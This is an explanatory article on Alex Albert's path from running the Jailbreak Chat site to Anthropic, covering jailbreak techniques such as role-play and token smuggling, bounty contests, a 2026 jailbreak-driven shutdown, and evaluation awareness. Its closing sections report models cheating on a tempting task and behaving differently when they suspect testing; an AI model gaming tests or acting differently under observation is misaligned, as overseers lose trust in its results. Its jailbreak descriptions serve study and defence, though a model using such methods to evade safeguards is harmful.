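# Alex Albert: from Jailbreak Chat to Anthropic

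## The student who catalogued ChatGPT jailbreaks, 2022 to spring 2023

Alex Albert works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He first became known in early 2023 as a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington who ran Jailbreak Chat, a public website of prompts that got ChatGPT to answer requests it normally refused. He joined Anthropic that June as a "resident prompt engineer", the title he gave in his newsletter post *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* (2023). He later led developer relations, helping outside programmers build on the company's models, and then Claude Relations. By May 2026 he was a product manager in Anthropic's research organisation.

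To build a chatbot, developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and doesn't consistently answer questions or decline them. Developers then fine-tune the model to answer some requests and refuse others, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Albert explained the method in *Report 7*, an issue of the newsletter he wrote that spring: people rate or rank the model's outputs, and the model learns from the ratings. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The word comes from iPhone owners, who "jailbroke" their phones to install apps that Apple had not approved.

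Albert gave the fullest account of how he started in an April 2023 interview with Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. The interview was an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution titled *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service with Alex Albert*. In the summer of 2022, he and his friends began playing with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, mostly to make it say funny things. By the autumn he was building small chat applications with it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, he used it for homework and whatever else came to mind until he found the Reddit forums where people traded jailbreaks, doing what he had done with GPT-3. Soon he was writing new jailbreaks almost daily and posting them there.

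Most of these early prompts relied on role-play. The best known, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), asked ChatGPT to play an AI without rules. In *Report #1*, the first issue of his newsletter, Albert (2023) compared a language model to an improvising actor, with ChatGPT playing a polite assistant unless a jailbreak gives it a different part.

### Jailbreak Chat and The Prompt Report

Albert built Jailbreak Chat because jailbreaks on Reddit were poorly organized. People posted them as huge blocks of text, a good one might be in a two-month-old thread, and nobody could easily tell which still worked. Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums, added his own, and put them on one site, with a button for copying each prompt and a link for sharing it. Visitors could submit their own jailbreaks and vote prompts up or down according to how well they worked, as Rachel Metz of Bloomberg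 reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (2023). He had planned a separate section for each language model, which is where the name came from, but dropped the plan when he found that the same prompts worked on all of them with slight changes.

OpenAI was updating ChatGPT about every two weeks, by Albert's estimate, so a prompt could stop working at any time. A falling vote count was the quickest public sign that one had. Albert came to think the site was valuable mainly for this feedback, which let people see what currently worked and build on it. He told Labenz he knew that OpenAI also looked at the site and used some of its ideas for further fine-tuning. In the newsletter issue of 20 April 2023, Albert announced that he had released the site's code as open source.

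The newsletter, The Prompt Report, grew out of the site. Albert started it in February 2023 to write about his jailbreaks and AI news, and it came out roughly weekly. A typical issue had a few news items, a prompting tip, a long list of links, a "jailbreak of the week" and some jokes. Much of the newsletter covered ordinary prompt engineering, which means writing and testing instructions so that a language model does a task well. The tip in the first issue was to tell ChatGPT that it was the world's leading expert on the question being asked. The same issue reported that Anthropic and other companies were advertising a new kind of job, prompt engineer, at salaries near $300,000 a year.

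### The jailbreak score

In mid-March Albert added a "jailbreak score" to the listings on the site. He wrote about 50 questions of rising severity, from requests for a swear word to requests for serious violence. He combined each jailbreak with each question and sent the result to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. He then had GPT-3.5 grade each answer "true" if it contained anything offensive and "false" if it didn't. The score was the number of "true" grades out of 50.

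Such a count doesn't show how serious the answered questions are. Suppose 20 of the 50 questions are mild, 20 middling and 10 grave. Prompt A gets offensive answers to all 20 mild questions and 15 of the middling ones but fails on every grave one, for a score of 35. Prompt B works on 8 mild questions, 12 middling ones and all 10 grave ones, for a score of 30. A scores higher, although anyone worried about misuse would want B blocked first.

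The grading is also a problem, because offensiveness differs from harm. An answer can count as a hit if GPT-3.5 stays in character and insults the user, even if it gives no information. Accurate instructions for something dangerous might count as a miss if their tone is calm and courteous. The same model also wrote and graded the answers, so a blind spot in writing them could easily carry over into grading them.

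Albert seems to have known that the score was rough. He held the jailbreaks he promoted on Twitter to a stricter test, requiring them to produce answers to the worst questions he could think of. In *Report #4* he also warned readers that he had computed the scores before GPT-4 came out and would update them once he had programming access to the new model. He had not yet done so when he spoke to Labenz in April. Early that month, Metz found that the site's top-rated prompt, which cast ChatGPT as an evil confidant, appeared to work only occasionally on GPT-4.

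### GPT-4 and the jailbreak of 16 March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and reported that it answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Albert did not believe this at first. He tried all of the roughly 70 jailbreaks on his site against the new model, and only 7 worked well enough for him to call them high-quality. He told VentureBeat the share that worked this well was under 10%. Most of the others could still get GPT-4 to produce curse words or a slightly offensive joke, but it refused requests for things like weapon-building instructions. Albert conceded that OpenAI's figure was "pretty much on the money".

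The two numbers measure different things, though. OpenAI counted how often the model answered forbidden requests, while Albert counted how many known jailbreaks still worked. His catalogue was also a fairly easy test for a new model, because users had tuned the prompts against older models and the prompts had been public for weeks, so OpenAI could study them. The result is good evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the known jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that the model would resist new ones. A new jailbreak appeared within days.

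Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student in computer science at Georgia Tech, had found an indirect method called "token smuggling", which disguises a forbidden request from the model. Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia* dated his discovery to less than two days after GPT-4's release. Albert remembered first seeing a version that Kumar had written for one specific prompt on Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Both accounts can be true, since Bing was already running on GPT-4. With Kumar's agreement, Albert combined the idea with one from a research paper to make a general prompt that would work for many kinds of question. He told VentureBeat that this took about a day.

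On 16 March he announced "the first jailbreak for ChatGPT-4" on Twitter, credited Kumar with the idea, and showed the model writing instructions for hacking into someone's computer. GPT-4 had launched two days earlier, not one day earlier as VentureBeat's headline said. According to Albert's *Report #5* (2023), the post drew more than 1.4 million views and reached fourth place on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Two days after the post, he publicised two more GPT-4 jailbreaks, which used stories nested inside stories.

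Albert had written that the prompt got around the content filters "every time", a strong claim to make within hours of finishing it. Three weeks later he wrote that a jailbroken GPT-4, asked how to hack a computer, gave about the most basic and inaccurate instructions imaginable. He thought the model was capable of far more and that fine-tuning was holding it back even after a jailbreak. His demonstration was therefore less alarming than it looked. It showed that GPT-4's refusals could fail, but not that the model would give real help to a criminal.

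He was also unsure why the method worked. His first theory was that GPT-4 or some filter around it recognised dangerous phrases but missed disguised ones. But later jailbreaks worked without disguising the phrases. In March he had told Vice that role-play no longer worked on GPT-4 and that jailbreakers would have to be more creative. In April, though, he jailbroke GPT-4 by giving it a short villain's scene to continue, a slight variation on the oldest trick in the catalogue. In *Report 8*, Albert (2023) said the scene had taken him less than ten minutes to write and had made him rethink how complex a GPT-4 jailbreak had to be.

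### Brockman's reply and the press

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, publicly replied to one of Albert's posts on 16 March. "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models," he wrote. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. OpenAI had hired specialists to do this to GPT-4 for months before its release, and Brockman now counted the public's unpaid attempts as part of the same effort. He expected the stakes to rise a lot over time and said OpenAI was considering a bounty programme or a network of red teamers.

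Brockman posted this at 6:19 in the evening, and Albert didn't announce the jailbreak that went viral until 10:04, so Brockman must have been responding to something earlier. His idea of a bounty was only partly realised. In April, OpenAI launched a programme that paid for reports of security flaws but excluded jailbreaks.

Albert soon drew press coverage. VentureBeat interviewed him over Twitter messages, and Vice ran a feature on him and Kumar. Bloomberg followed with a profile on 8 April, in which an OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models and learns from what they do, but warns, suspends or even bans users who keep submitting prompts that violate its policies. Freethink's *How ChatGPT "jailbreakers" are turning off the AI's safety switch* discussed Albert and Kumar alongside members of OpenAI's official red team and described red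 teaming as more or less officially sanctioned jailbreaking. Most of these pieces also reported Albert's reasons for publishing the prompts, which he had given in his newsletter on 23 March.

The newsletter's subscriber counts give a rough measure of the attention. Albert opened each issue by welcoming the people who had signed up since the last one. He welcomed 414 on 16 March, before the viral post, and 1,304 a week later, by which time the total had passed 2,500 in a little under a month of publishing. Weekly sign-ups were down to 672 by 6 April, then jumped to 2,195 on 13 April, after the Bloomberg profile and his popular Twitter thread on advanced prompting.

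### The catalogue as research data

Academic researchers began using the site almost at once, because they wanted to study jailbreaks that people actually used and Albert had already collected them. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, May 2023) used 78 prompts, all from Jailbreak Chat, which the researchers extracted from 11 February onwards and checked by hand. They sorted the prompts into three broad types, and a prompt could belong to more than one. Pretending changes the setting of the conversation, usually through role-play; attention shifting turns the question into some other task; and privilege escalation tries to lift the restrictions directly. Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts (97%).

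They then tested the prompts with a far more careful method than the jailbreak score. They wrote five questions for each of eight kinds of use that OpenAI prohibited, 40 in all, and put every question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with every jailbreak. They ran each combination five times because the models' answers vary from run to run. The 31,200 queries cost about $400, and the researchers judged the answers themselves instead of having a model do it. GPT-4 resisted better than GPT-3.5, as Albert had found, but the jailbreaks still got past the restrictions in many cases. Prompts that tried to lift the restrictions directly and combined several techniques were more likely to succeed.

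The 97% figure covers only jailbreaks that hobbyists on Reddit and Jailbreak Chat had thought of and liked enough to share, and other kinds of attack may have been just as effective. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) supports this possibility with two explanations of why jailbreaks work. Companies train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set one aim against the other. Safety training also covers a narrower range of inputs than the text the model first learned from, so a model may understand an unusual request without having learned to refuse it. The attacks the researchers designed from these two ideas did better on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 than the existing jailbreaks they tried, and worked on all 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' red-teaming material. If these explanations are right, a company that patches a public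 catalogue one prompt at a time leaves the underlying weaknesses in place.

Albert's site was one source among several in later, larger collections. *Do Anything Now* (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts, 1,405 of them jailbreaks, from websites, Reddit, Discord and existing datasets. Jailbreak Chat was one of the three websites, and the researchers treated everything on it as a jailbreak. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) drew on the site, along with forums and code repositories, for a set of 448 jailbreak prompts. *Do Anything Now* dates the site's last updates to May 2023, the same month Albert sent out the last numbered issue of The Prompt Report.

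## His case for publishing jailbreaks, and its critics

When Albert's jailbreak of GPT-4 went viral in March 2023, most replies were friendly, but a few people asked why he had done it. He gave three reasons in his next newsletter. First, a thousand people writing jailbreaks would find many more kinds of attack than ten researchers in a lab, and it was better to find the flaws now than in a far stronger model five years later. Second, jailbreaks would show what fine-tuning was hiding and what its drawbacks were. Third, they would draw in people who would never read a technical post about AI.

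He had started because jailbreaking was fun, and he told The Cognitive Revolution in April that this was still his main motive. He wrote the three reasons at least partly as a defence once strangers began asking, though that doesn't make them wrong.

### Amateurs against laboratories

Anthropic later ran two contests that come close to testing the first reason. It had built filters called Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then asked outsiders to find a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one technique that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden questions. In the first contest, Anthropic gave 183 participants ten questions and counted a jailbreak as successful only if it got detailed answers to all ten. They spent roughly 3,000 hours trying for a $15,000 reward, and VentureBeat reported that nobody succeeded.

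The second contest, in February 2025, was an open challenge that Anthropic ran with the bug-bounty company HackerOne. HackerOne's write-up, *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

A bigger crowd succeeded where a smaller one had failed, as Albert would have expected. The contests aren't directly comparable, because the first tested a prototype and the second a later version. Only four teams finished, so the main benefit of a crowd may be that it is more likely to include a few very good people, which is a somewhat different argument from saying that a thousand amateurs each add something.

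Amateurs can also copy one another, as Jailbreak Chat's heavy reliance on role-play suggests. Wei and colleagues did better by first working out why jailbreaks succeed. Academics have had a similar problem. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, the researcher Javier Rando complained that jailbreaking was turning into a new ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which research teams competed for the best score, and wasn't helping people understand the security of language models. Albert said several of his techniques deserved research papers, which he didn't have the means to write, and he posted them partly so that someone else might.

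### What fine-tuning hides and costs

The second reason was mostly about OpenAI's choices. Outsiders knew little about the guidelines the company gave the people who rated its models' answers. Albert told VentureBeat that he was worried about AI companies settling their models' values in private, not about GPT-4 swearing or giving terrible hacking advice. He wanted firm limits on things the law already forbids, such as making illegal drugs, but thought users should have far more control over everything else.

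He also believed that fine-tuning made models worse, through what he called "mode collapse". RLHF pushes a model towards answers that raters prefer. If the push is too strong, the model keeps giving the same few kinds of answer in the same voice, even though it learned from a huge variety of text. A heavily tuned model asked ten times for the opening of a story might write ten versions of the same one, while a base model might write ten quite different openings.

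His evidence for this was thin. In the newsletter he offered only a definition and a tweet by someone who preferred an older OpenAI model to ChatGPT. He told Metz that he thought ChatGPT imitated Hemingway better when jailbroken, but that was one person's taste. On the podcast he said that OpenAI's technical paper on GPT-4 also showed the loss. Labenz had read the paper and wanted to check it again for numbers.

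Labenz had tested an early GPT-4 that would attempt whatever he asked, so he was better placed than most to judge. He thought the released version might be a bit worse at playing doctor or lawyer, but he had seen nothing dramatic and suspected that confirmation bias was affecting his view. His early version had probably had some fine-tuning too, so he couldn't compare GPT-4 with its base model. Albert then narrowed his claim, saying he expected some loss in stories and sonnets, not much in everyday chat, and perhaps even an improvement at answering questions.

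The narrower claim is more plausible, but it is about variety, and a model can lose variety without losing ability, as when it gives the same correct answer to a sum every time. Jailbreaks are also a poor way to study the question, because they don't undo fine-tuning. A jailbreak prompt goes to the same fine-tuned model as any other prompt, so the answer shows how that model behaves in unusual circumstances. The base model might behave quite differently. Albert's finding that GPT-4 stayed vague even when jailbroken fits this explanation.

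### Getting the public's attention

Albert called jailbreaks "the clickbait of the AI world", and on the third reason he clearly got the attention he wanted, but it is less clear that people heard his message. VentureBeat introduced its interview with him as a "stark reminder" of the security risks of advanced AI, but in the interview he said that safety concerns about the current GPT-4 were "overplayed" and that he wanted people to discuss what society would look like in five years. He told Labenz that many people who saw an article about him asked what a jailbreak was and then what the point of it was.

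He had a reasonable answer to that problem, which he suggested to some OpenAI employees. The company could use jailbreaks to teach the public by showing a bad output and explaining why the model might have produced it and how the company was trying to prevent it.

### Telling OpenAI first

Security researchers often report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before publishing. Some readers asked why Albert hadn't done this. He replied that OpenAI already knew about many of these weaknesses, and that Kumar had tried to contact the company weeks before the GPT-4 post. GPT-4 had been out for only two days when the post appeared, so Kumar must have been writing about an earlier form of the attack, perhaps the one he used on Bing.

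Albert thought people should report some flaws confidentially, such as any that exposed users' private information. He considered jailbreaks different because he thought they did no material harm. A determined person could find much of the same information online. "GPT-5 could be a whole different ballgame," he told Labenz. He expected to need more discretion as models improved, but for the time being he thought public exposure was the best remedy.

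This is a sensible position for a weak model, but it requires the publisher to notice when a model stops being weak. Albert had already seen a warning sign when he tried the same jailbreak on both models. Claude gave much more detail than GPT-4, and he was "a little shocked" by some of it. His rule for what to publish also looks odd. He withheld the worst outputs but published the prompts that had produced them, so anyone could use the prompts to get the same results.

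The outside experts in the Bloomberg profile were cautious more than hostile. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, compared jailbreakers to the phone hackers of the 1950s. She saw mostly "playful hacker behavior" but thought people could use the same methods in less playful ways. She also called jailbreaks an early indication of how people would misuse AI tools. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, expected a race in which companies closed old jailbreaks and users found new ones. He had joined in himself, with a jailbreak that got ChatGPT to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. (It picked the wrong team.)

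The race Riedl described raises an objection that is harder to answer than the one he made. Albert told VentureBeat that companies usually didn't patch jailbreaks quickly, so a published prompt could keep working for weeks for anyone who wanted to use it. OpenAI's position was also awkward, because its policy was to warn or ban persistent rule-breakers, and a volunteer could lose an account for doing work the company found useful.

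### Who pays for jailbreaks

In April 2023, OpenAI launched a bug bounty that paid outsiders $200 to $20,000 for each security flaw they reported but excluded jailbreaks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). On the programme's page, which TechTarget quoted, OpenAI explained that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and asked people to report them through a separate form.

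Albert was disappointed, since Brockman had talked publicly about a bounty for red teamers a month earlier. Under the heading "OpenAI's jailbreak lip service", Albert guessed at the reasons: OpenAI was getting the work for free, didn't consider jailbreaks a serious concern, and couldn't reward endless variations of them. He partly agreed with all three. But he pointed out that OpenAI must have used a finite set of requests to measure GPT-4's improvement, and suggested paying people whose jailbreaks ended up in the test set for GPT-5. He thought OpenAI would probably never set up such a programme.

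He would have lost, although it took more than two years. Anthropic moved first. It had been running an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models, and in 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of a safety system it had not yet deployed. It paid the four winning teams in the February 2025 challenge $55,000 in total and opened another bounty later that year for an updated version of the filters.

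OpenAI followed in July 2025 with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which invited experienced researchers to find one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks, to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set the prize at $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, or $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI offered $25,000 again for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent.

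These bounties get around OpenAI's objection of 2023. Jailbreaks in general may not be discrete bugs, but a company can check whether one gets a model to answer all ten of these questions, and pay for it. The bounties are much less open than Jailbreak Chat, though. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted for OpenAI's permanent programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Ordinary jailbreaks still earn nothing. When OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in March, it again excluded them, giving as examples prompts that make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would easily find. Albert himself described such jailbreaks as minor in 2023. The companies have accepted his argument for using outsiders, but they want serious flaws reported privately.

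### The pause, regulation and power

Labenz also asked Albert about a proposal, made only weeks earlier, to pause development of the most powerful AI models for six months. Albert was reluctant to take a hard stand because his views were still "so fluid and evolving". He answered with three scenarios he had found on Anthropic's website. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as fine-tuning are enough to align AI (make it reliably do what people want), and the remaining problems are social and economic. In the intermediate one, existing methods fall short, but a lot of hard work solves the problem. In the pessimistic one, nobody ever solves it.

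Albert put himself in the intermediate scenario. He admitted that his confidence in people was a gut feeling he couldn't really put into words. He thought a pause might help people think about where AI was heading, but that they could do this while development continued. He considered government regulation "way too early" and thought it would cut off many of the benefits. His worst realistic fear was that a few people would control the technology and use it to run a state like the one in Orwell's *1984*. His remedy was to make AI transparent and available to everyone.

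These views partly conflict. If companies were deciding their models' values in secret, a law could have forced them to disclose more, and Albert offered no other way to compel them. Making AI available to everyone also becomes a riskier remedy as models grow more dangerous, which he had conceded when he talked about GPT-5.

### The harbinger and Fable 5

In the newsletter issue where he complained about the bounty, Albert called jailbreaks a "harbinger" of what would happen with far more powerful models if there was still no practical way to align them completely. On the podcast, he called one of the main defences, content filters that use a second model to check the first, a "band-aid", although he thought they caught most bad outputs. Such filters have since proved more effective than "band-aid" suggests. In Anthropic's tests, its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters of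 this kind, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

Filters were central to the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

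The cause was a jailbreak reported by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration feared that hostile actors could get past the models' safeguards, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem.

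Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. These are the company's own tests, and it had a great deal of money at stake. But according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so there is little evidence to weigh against them.

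The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. DW reported that the company had also agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

Albert was right that jailbreaks would outlast the weak models of 2023. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model completely resistant to them. He was also right that the stakes would rise, since a single report led to all of a product's users losing access for more than two weeks. If Anthropic's tests are sound, however, attackers gained almost nothing new from the jailbreak, and the government's response caused the disruption. The episode is better evidence that governments now take jailbreaks seriously than that this jailbreak was dangerous.

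It also changed the debate about regulation. Anthropic, where Albert now works, asked for "strong regulation" applied equally to all frontier developers, and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Because no such process existed, officials had been free to act on one report within three days of the launch.

Afterwards, Anthropic published a draft scale for judging how serious a cybersecurity jailbreak is. It considers how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that is already public gets the maximum score for being easy to find, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero. Everything Albert posted in 2023 would have scored the maximum on this measure.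 But the scoring stops if a jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers already have, and it would probably have stopped there for his GPT-4 demonstration, which produced basic and inaccurate hacking instructions.

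## Prompt engineer and head of developer relations at Anthropic, 2023 to 2024

Albert's April 2023 appearance on The Cognitive Revolution helped him find a job. When he mentioned that a jailbroken Claude gave more specific harmful answers than GPT-4, Labenz said he would put him on an email thread with people at Anthropic. A year later, in a second interview with Labenz, *Claude Interpreter*, Albert said he had got in touch with people at several AI labs after the first episode and ended up going through Anthropic's hiring process. He thanked Labenz for the exposure, but neither man said whether the email thread had led to the job.

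Albert graduated that spring, moved to another state and announced the job in his newsletter on 30 June. He told subscribers that he had "decided to switch career paths" and described Anthropic as an organisation trying to make sure the next decade goes smoothly.

In the announcement he called himself a "resident prompt engineer", but he told Labenz that his official title was "prompt engineer and librarian". These were almost certainly the same job. In its advert for a *Prompt Engineer and Librarian*, Anthropic wanted someone to work out the best ways of prompting its models and build a library of prompts and tutorials for customers, hence "librarian". The salary range was $175,000 to $335,000, so this may well be the job that Albert had mentioned in the first issue of The Prompt Report. Anthropic asked for "a creative hacker spirit", a love of puzzles and a talent for teaching technical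 ideas. It also invited applicants to send existing projects, and Albert had a jailbreak catalogue and a newsletter full of prompting tips.

A conference biography, AI Engineer's *Alex Albert*, lists him as a former software engineer at Google. Albert didn't mention this when he announced the Anthropic job or when he told Labenz how he got it. He was still a student in April and had joined Anthropic by the end of June, so if the biography is right, he was probably an intern at Google.

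Albert has given two accounts of how he started writing jailbreaks. In April 2023, he traced his start to GPT-3 and the Reddit forums. Later that year, in Anthropic's promotional video *Behind the prompt*, he said he began after reading the company's August 2022 paper on red teaming, which had him "hooked". Both could be true, but the April account is safer to rely on because he gave it before Anthropic employed him.

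### Prompts, tests and jailbreaks

At Anthropic, Albert helped large companies with their prompts and with building Claude into their products. He also worked on fine-tuning and evaluating models and took part in launches, including that of Claude 3 in March 2024.

In the video he called the company's approach to prompts "test-driven", meaning that the team ran every new prompt against a set of benchmarks. His jailbreak score had been a rough attempt at the same kind of measurement. He gave the example of a prompt for removing personal information from documents. The writer first tells Claude exactly what counts as personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers, then uses tags to separate the document from the instructions and includes several worked examples of the desired result. For harder tasks, Albert recommended letting Claude reason before it gives a final answer.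 A tester could run the prompt on documents containing known addresses and numbers, count how many Claude missed, and compare the total with that of the previous version.

He valued examples most. When he needed a new programming guide for Anthropic's collection, he gave Claude 3 Opus the subject and five guides he had already written, and got back one that matched his format and tone, even in the code comments.

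He also kept jailbreaking, and was now paid for it. "It's like part of my job is to try to jailbreak new Claude," he told Labenz. In 2023 he had complained that OpenAI was getting this work for free. He still thought of jailbreaking as a creative puzzle, best done with music on, and didn't expect to ever stop.

### The move to developer relations

Albert told Labenz that he had moved to a new role within "the past month", building and leading Anthropic's developer relations team. The episode is undated but almost certainly comes from May 2024. Labenz said that Albert had first appeared over a year earlier and that Claude 3 had been out for a couple of months. He also said the reasons Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI were back in the news that week, which fits mid-May, when two leaders of OpenAI's safety research resigned. Albert therefore probably changed jobs in April, since the press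 was still calling him a prompt engineer in early March.

He wanted to make Claude easier to use and build on. He thought the empty text box intimidated people, who often didn't know what to type, and he bet that it wouldn't be the final way of using AI. He also cared about details for programmers that he admitted were too dull for a podcast, such as how to format the data when Claude calls an outside program. Getting them right saved a developer five minutes here and there. He was disappointed that Anthropic had explained its use of customer data so badly. He said the company trained on customers' conversations only if its safety reviewers had flagged them, a user had sent feedback on them, or the customer had given permission.

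Much of the job was answering developers in public. In April 2024, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Albert on his blog. Albert explained that Anthropic had added a line to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's messages, to stop Claude from acting as if it could open web links. In August, some users complained that Claude's answers had become less helpful. Albert replied that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem and that Anthropic had not changed the model. Users could not check this themselves, so they had to trust what Anthropic told them, often through Albert.

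### The pizza sentence

Albert published his best-known post as a prompt engineer on 4 March 2024, the day Anthropic launched Claude 3. It was about a "needle in a haystack" test, which checks whether a model can find one fact in a very long text. The tester hides a sentence (the needle) among unrelated documents (the haystack) and asks a question that only that sentence can answer.

In this case the documents were about programming languages, startups and finding work you love. The needle was a claim that the International Pizza Connoisseurs Association had judged figs, prosciutto and goat cheese to be the most delicious topping combination. When asked about pizza toppings, Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the new models, quoted that sentence. It added that the sentence didn't fit with the other topics and that it suspected someone had put it there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".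 VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it* reproduced the post in full.

Albert wrote that he had never seen a language model do this. He called it "meta-awareness" and concluded that the industry needed more realistic tests. He also said Opus had recognised that this "had to be an artificial test constructed by us", but Opus had suggested either a joke or a test and had not said who was responsible. He quoted one output and didn't say how many others were like it.

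The post caused "a small stir in the AI community", according to Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic's Claude 3 causes stir* (2024). Live Science went further, writing that the model had "shocked experts" with apparent signs of awareness, though it also left plenty of room for scepticism. The essay *Claude Doesn't Want to Die* connected Opus's answer to AI risk, arguing that an AI would probably have to understand its own situation before it could threaten humanity. It described the answer as "fun" or "terrifying", depending on whom you ask.

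Sceptics had two main explanations. VentureBeat suggested that Opus might have read about needle-in-a-haystack tests in its training data and matched the pattern. Jim Fan, a senior research scientist at Nvidia, thought fine-tuning had taught the model to sound self-aware because human raters like such answers (quoted in Showmetech, 2024).

Fan's explanation accounts for the tone of the answer better than for its content, since Opus was right that the sentence didn't belong. But Opus didn't need self-knowledge to notice this, because a pizza ranking is obviously out of place in a stack of essays about startups.

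Albert himself was more cautious in May. He told Labenz that he hadn't expected the post to take off, that spotting a test doesn't mean a model is self-aware, and that nobody should jump to conclusions without more thorough evaluations. He added that Anthropic was tracking self-awareness under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing models and deciding what safeguards they need.

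### Evaluation awareness since then

Even if a model isn't conscious, it may behave better in a test if it can tell the test from ordinary use, which would mislead the people who rely on the result. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it has become much more common since 2024. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told safety researchers it would prefer everyone to be honest about what was happening.

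The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of its pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

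Anthropic uses a stricter measure that counts cases where a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, not just cases where it considers it. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) described this measure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a second model judges whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changes, or in which direction.

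Testers also cannot count on a model to mention its suspicions, as Opus did. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 report on Mythos 5 that the model was sometimes aware of being evaluated without mentioning it.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions.

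In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), tested models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence about testing. The previous version's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice called it very tentative. The added sentence also told the model that the benchmark measured "agent behaviour", which may be why it had an effect when OpenAI's plainer statement had none.

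In 2024, Albert recommended making tests more realistic. This was good advice, but it hasn't been enough. The OpenAI study used long tasks in which a model had to respond to warnings and obstacles. These tasks are far closer to real work than finding a sentence about pizza, but the models still behaved differently.

### Better tests and a cheap filter

Albert told Labenz which tests he wanted. Some would have models do jobs with many steps, such as writing and revising a change to a software project. Others would replace the needle test with tasks that require a model to draw conclusions from a whole text of 200,000 tokens (roughly 140,000 words). He also wanted many more expert-level questions in particular fields, like those in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. He hoped outside groups would build these tests, because companies kept publishing scores on existing tests that he considered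 poor.

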